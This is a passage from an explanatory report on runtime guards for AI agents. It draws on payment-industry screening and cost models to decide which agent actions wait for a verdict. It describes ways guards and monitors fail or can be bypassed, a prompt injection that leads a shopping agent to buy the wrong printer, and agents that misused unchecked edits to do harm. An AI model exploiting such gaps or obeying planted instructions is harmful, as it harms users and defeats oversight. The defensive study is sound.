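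Each case in that test combined ten attempts, which makes a low false-alarm rate harder to achieve than in a single run. On two benchmarks without tool calls, monitors that combined activations with text caught 64% and 72% of harmful cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. Probes can therefore work, but a good ranking score doesn't show that they will work at a false-alarm rate the operator can handle. Gao also calculates that setting a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases.

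### Reuse verdicts on identical content

If a guard has already judged an identical input, the operator can store the verdict and skip the model. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a guard that computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the content and looks it up among the stored verdicts. If it finds a match, the check uses no tokens. If only part of the content has changed, the guard sends the model the changed blocks and the earlier verdict.

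The number of checks avoided depends on how often content repeats. *ToolCaching* (2026) reports that over 40% of tool calls in a set of film-recommendation tasks were repeats. If the retailer could reuse verdicts for 40% of its result checks, it would avoid 4 of the 10 per instruction. Film recommendations may repeat more than customer orders do, so the retailer should count the repeats in its own logs.

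The fingerprint must cover everything that affects the verdict. A scan for planted instructions in the shop's returns policy depends only on that text and the guard, so its verdict can be reused until either changes. A request to refund order 4418, however, can be right in one conversation and wrong in another. If the fingerprint covers only the call, the second request gets the first one's verdict, but a fingerprint that covers the whole conversation will almost never match an earlier one.

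A second *AgentTrust* paper (2026) tries to avoid this problem by finding earlier cases with a similar meaning. Storing all of the model's verdicts barely helped, because its mistakes were reused as precedents. Storing only verdicts with independent support raised accuracy on the ambiguous cases from 70% to 84%. Similar cases are therefore useful as extra evidence for a guard, but too many errors remain to approve a refund on similarity alone.

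Even with exact matching, the guard does not recheck repeated content, so if it wrongly passes an attack once, every copy will pass until the stored verdict expires.

### Hold back only the side effect

An inline check doesn't have to stop all of the agent's work. The agent can continue with anything that has no outside effect while the operator holds back the payment, email or file change. If the check takes g seconds and the agent has w seconds of other useful work, the delay is:

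wait = the larger of 0 and g − w

Suppose the refund check takes 0.6 seconds and drafting the customer's email takes the agent 2 seconds. If the agent can start the email while the check runs, the check adds no delay. If it needs the payment system's confirmation before writing anything, it waits the full 0.6 seconds. The guard does the same amount of work either way, so this method can reduce delay but not the number of accelerators needed.

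Any action that the operator doesn't hold back can happen before the guard's verdict. *AgentDoG 1.5* copies events to its guard while the agent runs but holds back only the final reply. The retailer would have to hold back refunds and emails as well.

The facts can also change between the verdict and the action. While the agent's refund waits, an employee might refund the same order by hand. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) tested this kind of change and found that every policy that relied only on earlier verdicts let through the same 12 unsafe writes.

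The retailer can reduce this risk by having the database transaction that records the payment also check that the order hasn't already been refunded. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), checking such a condition took 0.19 milliseconds and comparing a version number kept by the system took 0.10 milliseconds. The agent shouldn't supply the version number, because it may guess one that happens to match.

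For shell commands, an operator can go further and run the command before deciding whether to approve it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) presents Caper, a system for commands whose text doesn't show what they will do. For example, "make clean" might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file in the project.

Caper works in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
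2. It runs the command with the network off, records the effects, and keeps the output from the agent.
3. It gives a language model a short report of file changes, attempted connections and reads of secret files.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and releases the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless task that used the same command. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% with no approval step, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. Without the report of effects, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

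In another test, Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code. Harm on the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, a benchmark of 682 coding tasks with more varied dangers, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both versions used a GPT-5.6 model to approve actions, so the comparison is a good test of what the approver needs to see, but not of auto mode with Anthropic's own model.

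Caper is a slow check. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds, and the environment added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 to a blocked one. Caper also examines just one run, so a program that delays its harm or detects the test could get past it. It can't undo anything that leaves the environment, so the retailer couldn't try out a refund this way, but it could have the agent queue the refund and release it once the verdict arrives.

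The hold must also cover actions that run in parallel. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested approval pauses in agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents. In five of the six frameworks, pausing one action didn't prevent another in the same step from taking effect before the person answered. The sixth had no way to require approval before an action. Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every outside action must pass through, which added about 1 millisecond per write. The retailer's payment system could refuse any refund that arrives without an approved verdict.

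## How payment firms divide real-time screening from later monitoring

Banks and card companies have long had to choose which checks to complete before a payment goes through. Three of their practices run checks at different times.

| Practice | Time limit | Possible verdicts | What happens to an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud scoring | While the cardholder waits for authorisation | Approve, decline or ask for more proof | The bank acts on the score at once, and an investigator may review the payment later |
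| Sanctions screening | Before the money moves, which for an instant euro payment means within 10 seconds | Release or stop | An analyst clears or blocks an ordinary transfer, but the bank rejects an instant one |
| Money-laundering monitoring | Usually none, because the payment has already gone through | Alert or no alert | An analyst investigates and may report the customer to the authorities |

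### Scoring a card payment while the customer waits

When someone pays by card, the shop asks the bank that issued the card to authorise the payment. The bank's system turns the transaction into a list of numbers, such as the amount and a code for the shop's terminal, and calculates a fraud score. The bank approves payments with low scores and refuses those with high scores. If the score is in between, it can ask for more proof, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. This lets the bank check uncertain cases with the customer, who knows whether the payment is genuine. The retailer's agent could likewise ask the employee whether order 4418 is the duplicate.

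Fraud is rare, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) reports that fraud generally makes up less than 1% of transactions, and that a bank can't act on alerts in real time if too many are false. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a system flags 80% of those along with 1% of the honest ones. It then flags 800 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones, so about 93% of its flags are wrong. An operator whose agent rarely does anything harmful should also expect most flags to be false.

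A bank can also review transactions again once it has more information. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long it took to block compromised cards on a real system. Only 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, while most took up to a week or ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further transaction within a day. Some compromised cards had three or more further transactions and were still in use.

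Rescoring a payment in light of later transactions can't recover that payment, but it can prevent the next one. Similarly, in a long agent run, a guard that passes a suspicious lookup at step 3 may detect an attack from the agent's actions at steps 4 and 5, in time to stop the email at step 7. The guard can therefore run asynchronously during the early steps and still limit the damage.

According to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), human investigators often examine suspicious transactions before the bank blocks a card. Blocking a card affects every later purchase, so it makes sense to spend more time on that decision than on refusing a single transaction.

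### Sanctions screening and the 10-second limit

Sanctions law forbids banks to handle money for certain people and organisations. Screening software compares the payer's and payee's names with the official lists of those people and organisations. Many people share a name with someone on a list, and spellings vary between languages, so the software flags a lot of innocent customers.

An analyst has time to compare other details, such as a date of birth, before releasing an ordinary bank transfer, but not an instant one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), known as the Instant Payments Regulation, requires the payee's bank to make the money available and confirm that it has done so within 10 seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. Actico, which sells screening software, says sanctions screening gets only half a second to one second of that time.

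If the payer's bank receives no confirmation within 10 seconds, the time-out fails closed, and the bank must immediately restore the payer's account as if the payment had never happened.

Before the regulation changed the screening rules, banks usually rejected flagged instant payments because they couldn't investigate them in time. The European Commission's *Instant payments factsheet* (2022) says that payment firms rejected 9.4% of cross-border instant payments in euros because of inefficient sanctions screening, and that 99.8% of these rejections were wrong. At those rates, firms would reject 9,400 of every 100,000 payments, and about 19 of those rejections would be correct.

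However, 9.4% was the highest rate that firms reported. The lowest was 0.4%, compared with almost zero for ordinary transfers. The figures also came from the industry, which had an interest in a lighter check. Even so, the lowest rate equals the false-block rate assumed for the retailer's guard.

Banks could resolve nearly all alerts on ordinary transfers without rejecting the payment because their analysts had time to review them. Some firms also sent flagged instant payments as ordinary transfers. An agent operator can provide a similar slower route by queuing flagged actions for human review.

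### Moving the check off the payment path

A banking task force first looked for ways to reduce the false alerts. The ECB's *Update on sanctions screening* (2022) reports the task force's initial conclusion that improving banks' internal processes would not be enough. The EU then changed when the check happens.

Article 5d of the regulation requires a bank that offers instant transfers to check all its customers against the relevant sanctions lists at least once every calendar day, and immediately whenever a new or amended listing takes effect. Neither bank may check the payer or payee against those lists again while an instant payment is under way. The rule took effect on 9 January 2025.

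This works because the result depends on who the customer is, which changes slowly. Each bank screens its own customers, so both the payer and the payee have already been checked before anyone orders a payment. The check can also still stop payments. According to the European Commission's *Q&As on IPR implementation* (2024), a bank that gets an alert on a customer should suspend that customer's instant payments until it has established that the alert is false. The EU therefore moved the check earlier rather than replacing it with an audit of completed payments.

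Under the new timing, a false match can stop all of a customer's instant payments, rather than just one, until an analyst clears it. Banks also can't leave weekend alerts until Monday, because the Commission expects them to start and finish the check on the same calendar day. If a new listing takes effect after the day's check, they have to run the check again. They have a strong reason to do so quickly, because the maximum fine for a company that breaks Article 5d must be at least 10% of its annual turnover.

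An agent operator can likewise run a check in advance if its result depends on something that changes slowly. The retailer could approve tools, suppliers' bank accounts and email domains in advance, then have code look up the results during a run. It can't approve the refund of order 4418 in advance, because that decision depends on what the customer bought and what the employee asked for.

### What the change leaves out

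Article 5d covers only EU-wide measures that freeze a person's or organisation's assets or forbid others to make money available to them. A bank may still screen individual instant payments for other purposes:

- **Other EU sanctions.** Some measures restrict dealings with a company without freezing its assets. The Commission was asked about the Russian oil company Rosneft as an example, and answered that banks must use appropriate tools to comply with such measures.
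- **Lists from outside the EU's own system.** These include member states' national lists and foreign ones, such as those of the United States and the United Kingdom. United Nations sanctions come under the new rule only once the EU has put them on its own list.
- **Money-laundering and terrorist-financing law.** The regulation leaves these duties unchanged.

The ban on screening during the payment also doesn't apply to ordinary transfers, or when either bank is outside the EU, subject to arrangements for the wider European Economic Area. The European Commission says a bank may check details in the payment itself if the daily customer check can't cover them.

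The EU removed one common list check from the payment path, but how much this helps depends on which other lists a bank uses. A bank that screens every payment against a US list may keep much of its old system, along with the false alerts from that list.

Better evidence should come from payment firms themselves, which the regulation requires to report the share of transactions they reject because of EU sanctions. SBS Software, which supplies banks, says the first report was due on 9 April 2026, a year later than planned, and covers only the last weeks of 2022. Under the regulation's text, however, the first report covers the period up to the end of the previous calendar year. The EU's banking authority (EBA, 2026) has since standardised how national regulators pass on the data.

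Rejections from the years before and after the change will be only roughly comparable, because a rejection used to mean that the bank had flagged a payment. The Commission suggests that it could now mean that the daily check has flagged the account placing the order. The regulation requires the Commission to evaluate Article 5d by October 2028, including whether it prevents unnecessary obstacles to instant payments.

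### The check that the regulation added

Since 9 October 2025, the same regulation has also required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the account number before the customer authorises a transfer. If the two don't match, the bank warns that the money might go to someone else. If they almost match, it shows the name registered for the account, and in either case the customer may still go ahead.

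The bank must refund the payer if it fails to make the check and the money goes to the wrong account as a result. It isn't liable for a payment to the wrong account number if it carries out its duties and the customer ignores the warning.

A person warned about a name mismatch might stop and call the supplier, but an agent may read the warning and continue with the payment. The operator should therefore block the payment or ask a person to decide. A near match can be harmless, as when a name lacks an accent, so code could pass the simple cases and send the rest to a guard.

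The regulation also lets customers ask their bank to cap instant payments, per payment or per day. The bank must refuse any order over the cap. The retailer could set a similar limit in its payment system. A misled agent can't change the limit there, and checking it doesn't require a language model.

### Money-laundering monitoring looks for patterns

One payment is rarely enough evidence of money laundering. A customer who receives €9,000 and sends €8,900 abroad the same day may be paying for a boat. If this happens every week, with money from a different stranger each time, the customer appears to be moving funds for someone else. The bank can see that pattern only by comparing payments over time.

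Monitoring systems therefore mostly check completed payments. A rule or model raises an alert, and an analyst examines the customer's history. The analyst may close the case or file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. By then the money has usually gone, but the report can help an investigation and the bank can watch the account more closely.

Agents also produce patterns that no single check can catch. A support agent has good reason to look up one customer's address, but if the same employee's instructions lead it to look up 5,000 addresses in a week, something is probably wrong. The retailer exempted order lookups from inline checks to save capacity, and a nightly count of lookups per employee would cover part of that gap. The count would need only ordinary code and could run when traffic is low.

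Monitoring after the payment does not delay customers, but it produces a large number of alerts that the bank must pay people to read. Aite's *AML model risk management too critical to ignore* (2022) reports that financial institutions turn a very low percentage of monitoring alerts into suspicious activity reports, and that the investigation team is often the largest in the department.

### The claim that 90% of alerts are false

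Vendors often say that 90% or more of money-laundering alerts are false. *SEPA Instant Payments and the End of Batch Screening*, from the compliance company sanctions.io, says "up to 90%" and credits the consultancy McKinsey. Operators shouldn't treat 90% as an established average, because the original measurement has not been traced and "up to" would make the figure an upper limit anyway.

A figure of that size is plausible, since 93% of flags in the card example were wrong even though the system wrongly flagged only 1% of honest payments. For the same reason, readers can learn little about a guard's quality from a claim that 90% of its alerts are false unless they also know what share of actions are harmful and what share of those the guard misses.

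The meaning of "false" also varies. If a bank counts as false every alert that doesn't lead to a report, it includes cases where the analyst lacked evidence or made a mistake. A report doesn't prove a crime either. The Commission's 99.8% figure covers sanctions matches on instant payments, where a name either belongs to the listed person or doesn't, so it can't support the claim about money laundering.

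### Below-the-line testing

A bank that reviews its alerts can learn how many are false, but not which suspicious transactions the system missed. Banks use below-the-line testing to look for these misses. Sphinx's *AML Model Validation Requirements* describes how a bank lowers an alert threshold, replays past transactions, and reviews a sample of the alerts that appear only at the lower setting. Sardine, another vendor, says that if reviewers keep finding suspicious cases in the sample, the original threshold is too high.

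In Abrigo's example, a rule raises an alert for any wire transfer of $50,000 or more. To test above the line, the bank raises the threshold to $100,000 and reviews a sample of the alerts to see whether they are useful. To test below it, the bank might lower the threshold to $40,000. Suppose this produces 2,000 extra alerts from last year's payments, and reviewers find that 6 of a random sample of 200 deserved an investigation. That 3% rate suggests about 60 missed cases between $40,000 and $50,000, though an estimate based on only 6 cases is imprecise.

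CBUAE's *Post-Implementation Testing, Tuning, and Validation*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, says that people who neither developed nor use a model should generally be the ones to validate it. It also says banks should test proposed changes on sample or historical data before adopting them. US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their general guidance on models, in April 2026, according to Stout's *Modernizing AML Transaction Monitoring Model Risk Management*, so advice that still refers to SR 11-7 is out of date.

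Below-the-line testing suits a guard that produces a score. If the retailer's guard blocks refunds with a score of 0.8 or more, a reviewer could examine some that scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A guard that returns only "allow" or "block" has no such band to sample, although a language model's probability for the word "block" can sometimes serve as a score.

Sampling only just below the threshold misses some cases. A criminal who knows about the $50,000 threshold can send $15,000, well below the range that the bank samples. A guard can also give a harmful action a very low score because it misinterprets the request, and an exempt action, such as a project edit in Claude Code, gets no score. The operator therefore also needs to sample from the rest, including exempt actions.

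### Holding a suspicious payment

A hold gives a bank time to investigate without refusing the payment. In the UK, a bank can usually delay an outgoing payment only until the end of the next business day after it receives the order. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 extend this to the end of the fourth business day if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer. The bank can use the extra time to contact the customer or the police.

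The EU's 10-second limit helps a customer at a checkout who needs the payment to arrive quickly, while the UK rule allows a delay that can help someone whom a fraudster has persuaded to transfer their savings. A long hold is reasonable only if the bank applies it to a small share of payments and has people ready to investigate them.

Holds would suit the retailer's refunds, since few customers need the money within seconds. Suppose one instruction in ten leads to a refund, which makes 20,000 refunds a day, and the guard holds 1% of them. Reviewing these 200 refunds for five minutes each would take about 17 hours a day, or roughly two full-time shifts. Approving every instruction at 10 seconds each would take 556 hours a day and give reviewers much less time to think about each decision.

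A hold needs a deadline and a default action. If nobody reviews a refund by the end of the day, the system has to release it, refuse it or pass it to someone else. Without such a rule, refunds that an understaffed review team doesn't reach stay unpaid, even though nobody decided to refuse them.

### Labels arrive late and for only some cases

To measure a guard's miss rate, the operator must eventually learn which actions were harmful. In online shopping, this information often comes from a chargeback, in which the bank returns the cardholder's money after a dispute. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that these labels arrive late because the cardholder first has to notice the misuse and then file the dispute. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label a blind period, when the usual measures of a model's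 accuracy are unreliable.

An early measurement can make a poor guard look excellent. Suppose criminals make 1,000 fraudulent payments and the bank's system stops 600 of them. The true miss rate is 40%. If the bank discovers the other 400 at the pace at which the real system blocked compromised cards, its estimates would change as follows:

| Time since the fraud | Missed frauds discovered | Apparent miss rate |
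|---|---|---|
| One hour | 4 | 0.7% |
| One day | 120 | 17% |
| After all disputes | 400 | 40% |

Even the last row depends on customers noticing every fraud. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some people rarely check their card statements, so some frauds are never labeled.

Labels also cover mainly the payments that the system had already flagged, because investigators have time to review only a small number of alerts. If a bank retrains its model only on those cases, the model learns more about familiar fraud and little about the kinds it misses. It may still appear to improve, because it gets better at the cases that investigators see.

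Dal Pozzolo and colleagues built a method around these two problems, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* describes. They use both the investigators' recent verdicts and the older transactions whose labels have since arrived. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), which shares a co-author with that work, trains a separate classifier on each group and combines their scores:

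fraud score = w × feedback score + (1 − w) × delayed score

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. The feedback classifier learns from recent alerts, which helps it keep up when criminals change their methods. The delayed classifier learns from a much broader but older set of payments. Suppose a payment involving a new kind of fraud scores 0.9 on the feedback classifier and 0.3 on the delayed one. With w at 0.5, the combined score is 0.6, so a bank with a threshold of 0.5 would catch the payment, which the delayed classifier alone would have passed.

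The feedback classifier can't solve the problem of selective labels by itself, because a new fraud has to trigger an alert before an investigator can label it. Watching the inputs for unusual changes doesn't solve it either, because, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes, fraudsters adapt their methods while keeping the statistical profile of honest transactions. A bank therefore needs to investigate some payments that raised no alert, even though most of those investigations will find no fraud.

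Retraining an agent's guard raises the same problem. If the retailer's staff review only blocked refunds, they will find and correct false blocks, and retraining on those corrections will make the guard more permissive. They won't see the harmful refunds that it passed, so they won't make any corrections that would make it stricter.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

**Payments have standard fields.** A fraud model receives the amount, the terminal and other data in the same form each time. An agent's action may be a shell command or an email, and its effect depends on the wording and on earlier steps. Kang and colleagues' airline guard, for example, needed the conversation to judge a booking change. A payment-style model could still score the retailer's refunds by amount, account and order history, but it would help little with the text of an email.

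Cardholders report missed fraud because they see the charge on their statement and want their money back. A retailer's customer will probably complain if the guard blocks a refund, but has no reason to complain about an extra one. Complaints would therefore give the retailer much more information about false blocks than about misses. If an agent leaks an address, the customer may never find out, or may not connect a later scam with the retailer. The retailer therefore has to create its own labels, for example by comparing refunds with orders and returned goods every month.

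**Card criminals have limited chances to experiment.** According to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, they have a limited supply of stolen or cloned cards, and the bank judges each card by its own history. Delayed feedback also leaves them unsure what the system has learned from each attempt. Someone attacking an agent can rewrite a planted instruction with almost no effort and may see at once from the agent's reply whether it worked. A miss rate measured on last month's attacks can therefore become outdated faster for an agent than for a card system.

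The rules on payee checks determine when a bank must refund the payer and when the payee's bank must compensate the payer's bank. They don't assign the loss if an agent misreads an instruction and authorises a valid transfer to the wrong supplier. A bank that checked the name properly is not liable under the regulation for the wrong account number. The operator would then need to settle responsibility for the loss in its contracts with the companies that supply the model, the tools and the guard.

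Some payments are reversible. Chargebacks can return a cardholder's money, and an instant payment that receives no confirmation goes back automatically, but completed instant transfers are harder to recover. An agent can reverse an edit to a file if the operator keeps the old version, but it can't take back an email that the recipient has read. A bank is willing to approve most card payments quickly partly because it can repair mistakes, so an operator shouldn't copy that policy for actions that it can't undo.

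### When an agent makes the payment

Agents have also started to use payment systems. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses cryptographically signed mandates to authorise purchases. A signature can show that a mandate is genuine and unaltered.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tests an AP2-style shop with four agents. One takes the user's request, one supplies products and prices, one processes payments, and one manages the user's credentials. The paper argues that signed mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that led to it.

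Suppose a user asks for the cheapest suitable printer, and a merchant's product description contains hidden instructions to choose an expensive one. The shopping agent follows them and prepares a mandate for the wrong printer. The payment processor has no reason to refuse, because the signature is valid, the merchant is real and the amount is normal for a printer. A bank's fraud checks might not flag the purchase either. To catch the error, a guard would have to compare the purchase with the user's original request before anyone signs the mandate. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) addresses the same weakness and proposes a defence for AP2.

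*Hardening x402* (2026) adds fixed checks around payments made with x402, an open standard for internet payments. Before a payment goes out, the software filters personal data from the accompanying information and applies a spending policy. It also guards against replays, in which someone submits the same payment again. The spending policy and replay guard are meant to limit attacks that drain an agent's wallet through manipulated tool results. The paper presents these controls as an addition to defences inside the agent.

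Such controls can't check whether the agent chose the right printer, but they can limit the loss when it chooses badly, whether through a mistake or an attack. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a Cointelegraph report about an agent that accidentally sent $442,000 to someone begging for money. A per-payment limit below that amount, enforced outside the agent, would have stopped the transfer regardless of why the agent made it.

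## Decide which actions must wait for a verdict

A spending limit can stop a $442,000 mistake, but mistakes below the limit still go through. The operator has to decide which of the actions below the limit are worth delaying until a guard has judged them. An inline check delays every action it covers, but it prevents a loss only when the action is harmful, which is rare.

### When an inline check pays for itself

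Suppose that a share p of a certain kind of action is harmful, and that each harmful one costs the operator L. Without a guard, the expected loss per action is p·L. A guard that catches a share r of the harmful actions prevents p·r·L of that loss. In return, the operator pays c for computing and waiting on each action, plus B whenever the guard wrongly stops a harmless one. If f is the false-block rate, the check pays when:

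p·r·L > c + f·B

Strictly, f applies only to the harmless actions, but when p is small these are nearly all of them.

Two invented cases use the same guard. One action in 10,000 is harmful (p = 0.0001), and the guard catches 83% of harmful actions (r = 0.83). Each check costs $0.001. The false-block rate is 0.4% (f = 0.004), and each false block costs $2. Anthropic measured r and f for auto mode on coding work, so they may not hold for payments.

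| Per action | $50 refund | $50,000 supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented, p·r·L | $0.004 | $4.15 |
| Computing and waiting, c | $0.001 | $0.001 |
| False blocks, f·B | $0.008 | $0.008 |
| Net result | $0.005 lost | $4.14 gained |

The check costs about twice what it saves on the refund, but it saves about 460 times its cost on the supplier payment. It breaks even when the potential loss is about $108.

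False blocks make up 89% of the cost in both cases. If the retailer checked its 20,000 daily refunds this way, it would spend $20 on computing and waiting and $160 on 80 false blocks, to prevent $83 of losses. Halving the false-block rate would cut the total cost by 44%, while halving the price of computing would hardly change it. If an employee paid $30 an hour is watching the screen, the cost of a 0.6-second delay rises to half a cent, but false blocks would still account for more than half of the total.

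B is easy to get wrong. According to Anthropic, a false block in auto mode requires a single retry. If every false block cost 5 cents, the break-even loss would fall to about $14, and the $50 refund would justify a check. But some false blocks end the task, and the customer may shop elsewhere. If 95% of false blocks cost 5 cents and the other 5% cost $39, the average cost is $2. The operator therefore needs to know how many false blocks end a task as well as how many occur.

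L, the average loss, should be calculated separately for each group of actions that the operator can tell apart before the check. Suppose 99 of 100 harmful refunds cost $50 and one costs $50,000. Ordinary code can read the amount, so the retailer could get nearly all the benefit by checking only the large refunds, even though the overall average of about $550 would seem to justify checking every one. An average also understates the importance of a loss that could bankrupt the company.

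### What an audit can still recover

An audit comes after the action, so it can recover only the reversible part of the loss. It can also prevent the same thing from happening again. Let d be the share of harmful actions that the audit recognises, v the share of the loss that the operator can still reverse by then, and R the loss from repeats that the discovery prevents. If k is the cost of the review, including time spent on false alarms, auditing an action pays when:

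p·d·(v·L + R) > k

Suppose the retailer runs the same guard on its $50 refunds overnight and can recover 60% of a wrong refund, or $30, the next day. Computing costs $0.001 per refund. A false alarm takes a minute of a reviewer's time, worth $0.50, so k = $0.001 + 0.004 × $0.50 = $0.003. The expected recovery per refund is 0.0001 × 0.83 × $30 = $0.0025, slightly less than k.

The result changes when errors repeat, and an agent that misreads the returns policy once will probably misread it again. If finding one wrong refund prevents five more, R is $250 and the benefit rises to $0.023, almost eight times the cost.

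An inline block can reveal a persistent fault too, if someone investigates it. When both methods catch the same share of harmful actions and prevent the same repeats, R cancels out, and waiting is the better choice when:

p·r·(1 − v)·L > c + f·B − k

Waiting for a verdict saves the operator only the part of the loss that it couldn't recover later. With these figures, the inline check costs $0.006 more than the audit, so waiting is worthwhile if the unrecoverable part exceeds about $72. A wrong $50 refund leaves $20 unrecovered, so the audit is the better choice. If the retailer could recover only 10% of a wrong $50,000 instant transfer, it would lose $45,000, so the transfer should wait.

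The share of an action's effects that can be reversed usually shrinks with time. A developer can undo a file edit weeks later, but not what the edited file did when someone ran it.

To prevent repeats, the operator has to change something after the audit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys supplies. Software reviews the agent's recent record for signs of growing risk. If it finds them, it lowers the maximum commitment the agent can make alone or requires human review for newly discovered suppliers. In the decision rule, such a finding raises the estimate of p. Even a modest increase can justify an inline check, because checking a $50 refund breaks even when one refund in 4,600 is harmful.

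### Hold an action while someone decides

An operator can hold an agent's action, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for agents, explains that a monitor limited to releasing or refusing an action has to decide at once, often when the user's intent is unclear. It will therefore either block legitimate work or let attacks through. With a hold, the agent can continue while a person or a slower guard gathers more evidence.

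Holds don't work when the agent needs an action's actual result, such as the contents of a web page. In those cases, the monitor has to decide before the request goes out. The monitor must also tell the agent when it refuses a held action. Otherwise the agent might email a customer that a refund is on its way when the monitor has refused it.

A hold also takes staff time. Suppose the retailer screens its $50,000 payments with a guard like auto mode's fast filter, which misses only 6.6% of harmful actions but flags 8.5% of harmless ones. A reviewer spends five minutes, worth $2.50, on each flagged payment, which averages about 21 cents across all payments. If the reviewer stops every harmful payment that the filter flags, the net gain is $4.46 per payment, compared with $4.14 for the automatic check.

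That advantage disappears if the reviewer stops fewer than 93% of them. The testers in Anthropic's approval study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. They were clicking through prompts rather than investigating a held payment, but the retailer should still use planted cases to test its reviewers before relying on them.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

An operator who applies the rule to each action separately can miss harm that adds up across actions. Suppose a misled agent sends ten refunds of $40 to the same card. Each is below the $108 break-even point, so none gets an inline check, but together they cost $400. The retailer can instead use the running total for each card as L, so that the third refund brings the total to $120 and triggers a check. Code can keep this total with very little computation, and the same check catches an attacker who splits a large refund into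 small ones.

Other combinations don't add up to a number. Reading a customer's address is normal, and so is emailing a courier, but the two together may leak the address to the wrong company. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) sorts the cases in four existing tests of agent safety by what a guard would have to see to recognise the risk:

| Test | One step's output | The proposed action | The sequence of steps | The state of the whole task | Total |
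|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,054 |
| WASP | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 215 | 2,235 | 577 | 30 | 3,057 |

Only 31 of the 4,159 cases require the guard to work out where the task stands under the company's policy. Nearly all the cases that depend on a sequence of actions come from one test. A guard could therefore catch 83% of harmful actions in most published tests and still miss nearly all gradual harm. The researchers who classified the cases had a reason to find this gap, since they were presenting a new benchmark to fill it, but a somewhat different classification would probably show the same imbalance.

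To catch gradual harm, a guard needs information about earlier steps. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system that considers an action's origins when deciding whether to allow it. These can include the model call that produced a message, the exchange between agents that led to the action, and earlier approvals. The retailer could use a similar rule to block any email containing data from another customer's record.

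Such a check belongs at the last step before the harm becomes irreversible. If one run in 10,000 would end in a leak that costs $5,000, and a check on the outgoing email catches half of these leaks, the check saves an average of $0.25 per run and costs $0.009. Single-action checks on ten earlier lookups would cost $0.09 and catch none of the leaks.

The retailer can let lookups run without waiting for an inline model check, but it still has to log them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation (evaluating an action) from enforcement (blocking, changing or reversing it). It argues that the mediator must be present at every point, even if it never intervenes, because audits and later decisions depend on a complete record.

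### Does every action need an inline verdict?

The clearest case for checking every action comes from *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a control layer in which an agent's action runs only if a boundary outside the agent has explicitly authorised it. Safety Sentry, the guard from Chen and colleagues, also rules on every proposed action before it runs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder, who in 1975 called it complete mediation, meaning that every access to a protected object must pass through the authorisation that governs it. Complete mediation works only if the agent has no other way to act.

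The best argument for this position is that an operator often learns which actions were dangerous only after the damage is done. If the operator exempts one kind of action from checks, an attacker can look for a way to do harm with it. In the test by Ji and colleagues, agents used auto mode's unchecked project edits in this way even without an attacker.

Whether the retailer can afford to check everything depends on whether a model or a rule in ordinary code gives the verdict. Model checks on all 2 million daily tool calls would cost $18,000 a day, or $0.009 each, including $16,000 for 8,000 false blocks. A rule is much cheaper. If it costs a millionth of a dollar per check, wrongly blocks one action in 100,000 and catches only 30% of harmful ones, it would pay for itself if a harmful action costs the retailer more than 70 cents. A list of permitted tools and amounts can authorise an action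 explicitly, so the retailer could meet the strict requirement without sending every lookup to a model.

Asking a person about every action would be worse. Chen and colleagues warn that users who are routinely interrupted learn to approve the most consequential alerts without scrutiny. Their guard has an adjustable threshold to limit this. If the guard doesn't refuse an action, it runs the action only when the probability of "execute" is a large enough share of the combined probability of "execute" and "ask". An operator could require a larger share for a payment than for a draft, without retraining the guard or weakening its refusals.

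No one argues as clearly for the opposite position, that sampling is enough for low-risk actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes close, suggesting that automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions while people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. But an automated policy can still be an inline check, and the paper doesn't claim that a sample could replace it. Anthropic goes further with auto mode's exemption for edits inside a project. It relies on developers to review the changes later, but doesn't specify what share of them developers must read.

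The rule supports skipping the inline model check for the $50 refund, but it gives less support to replacing that check with a small sampled audit. Auditing 1% of the 20,000 daily refunds would recover only about 50 cents of the $100 that harmful refunds cost each day. The audit is useful mainly because it can reveal a repeated fault or a rise in p, so it is enough only if the retailer can bear the remaining loss and acts on the findings.

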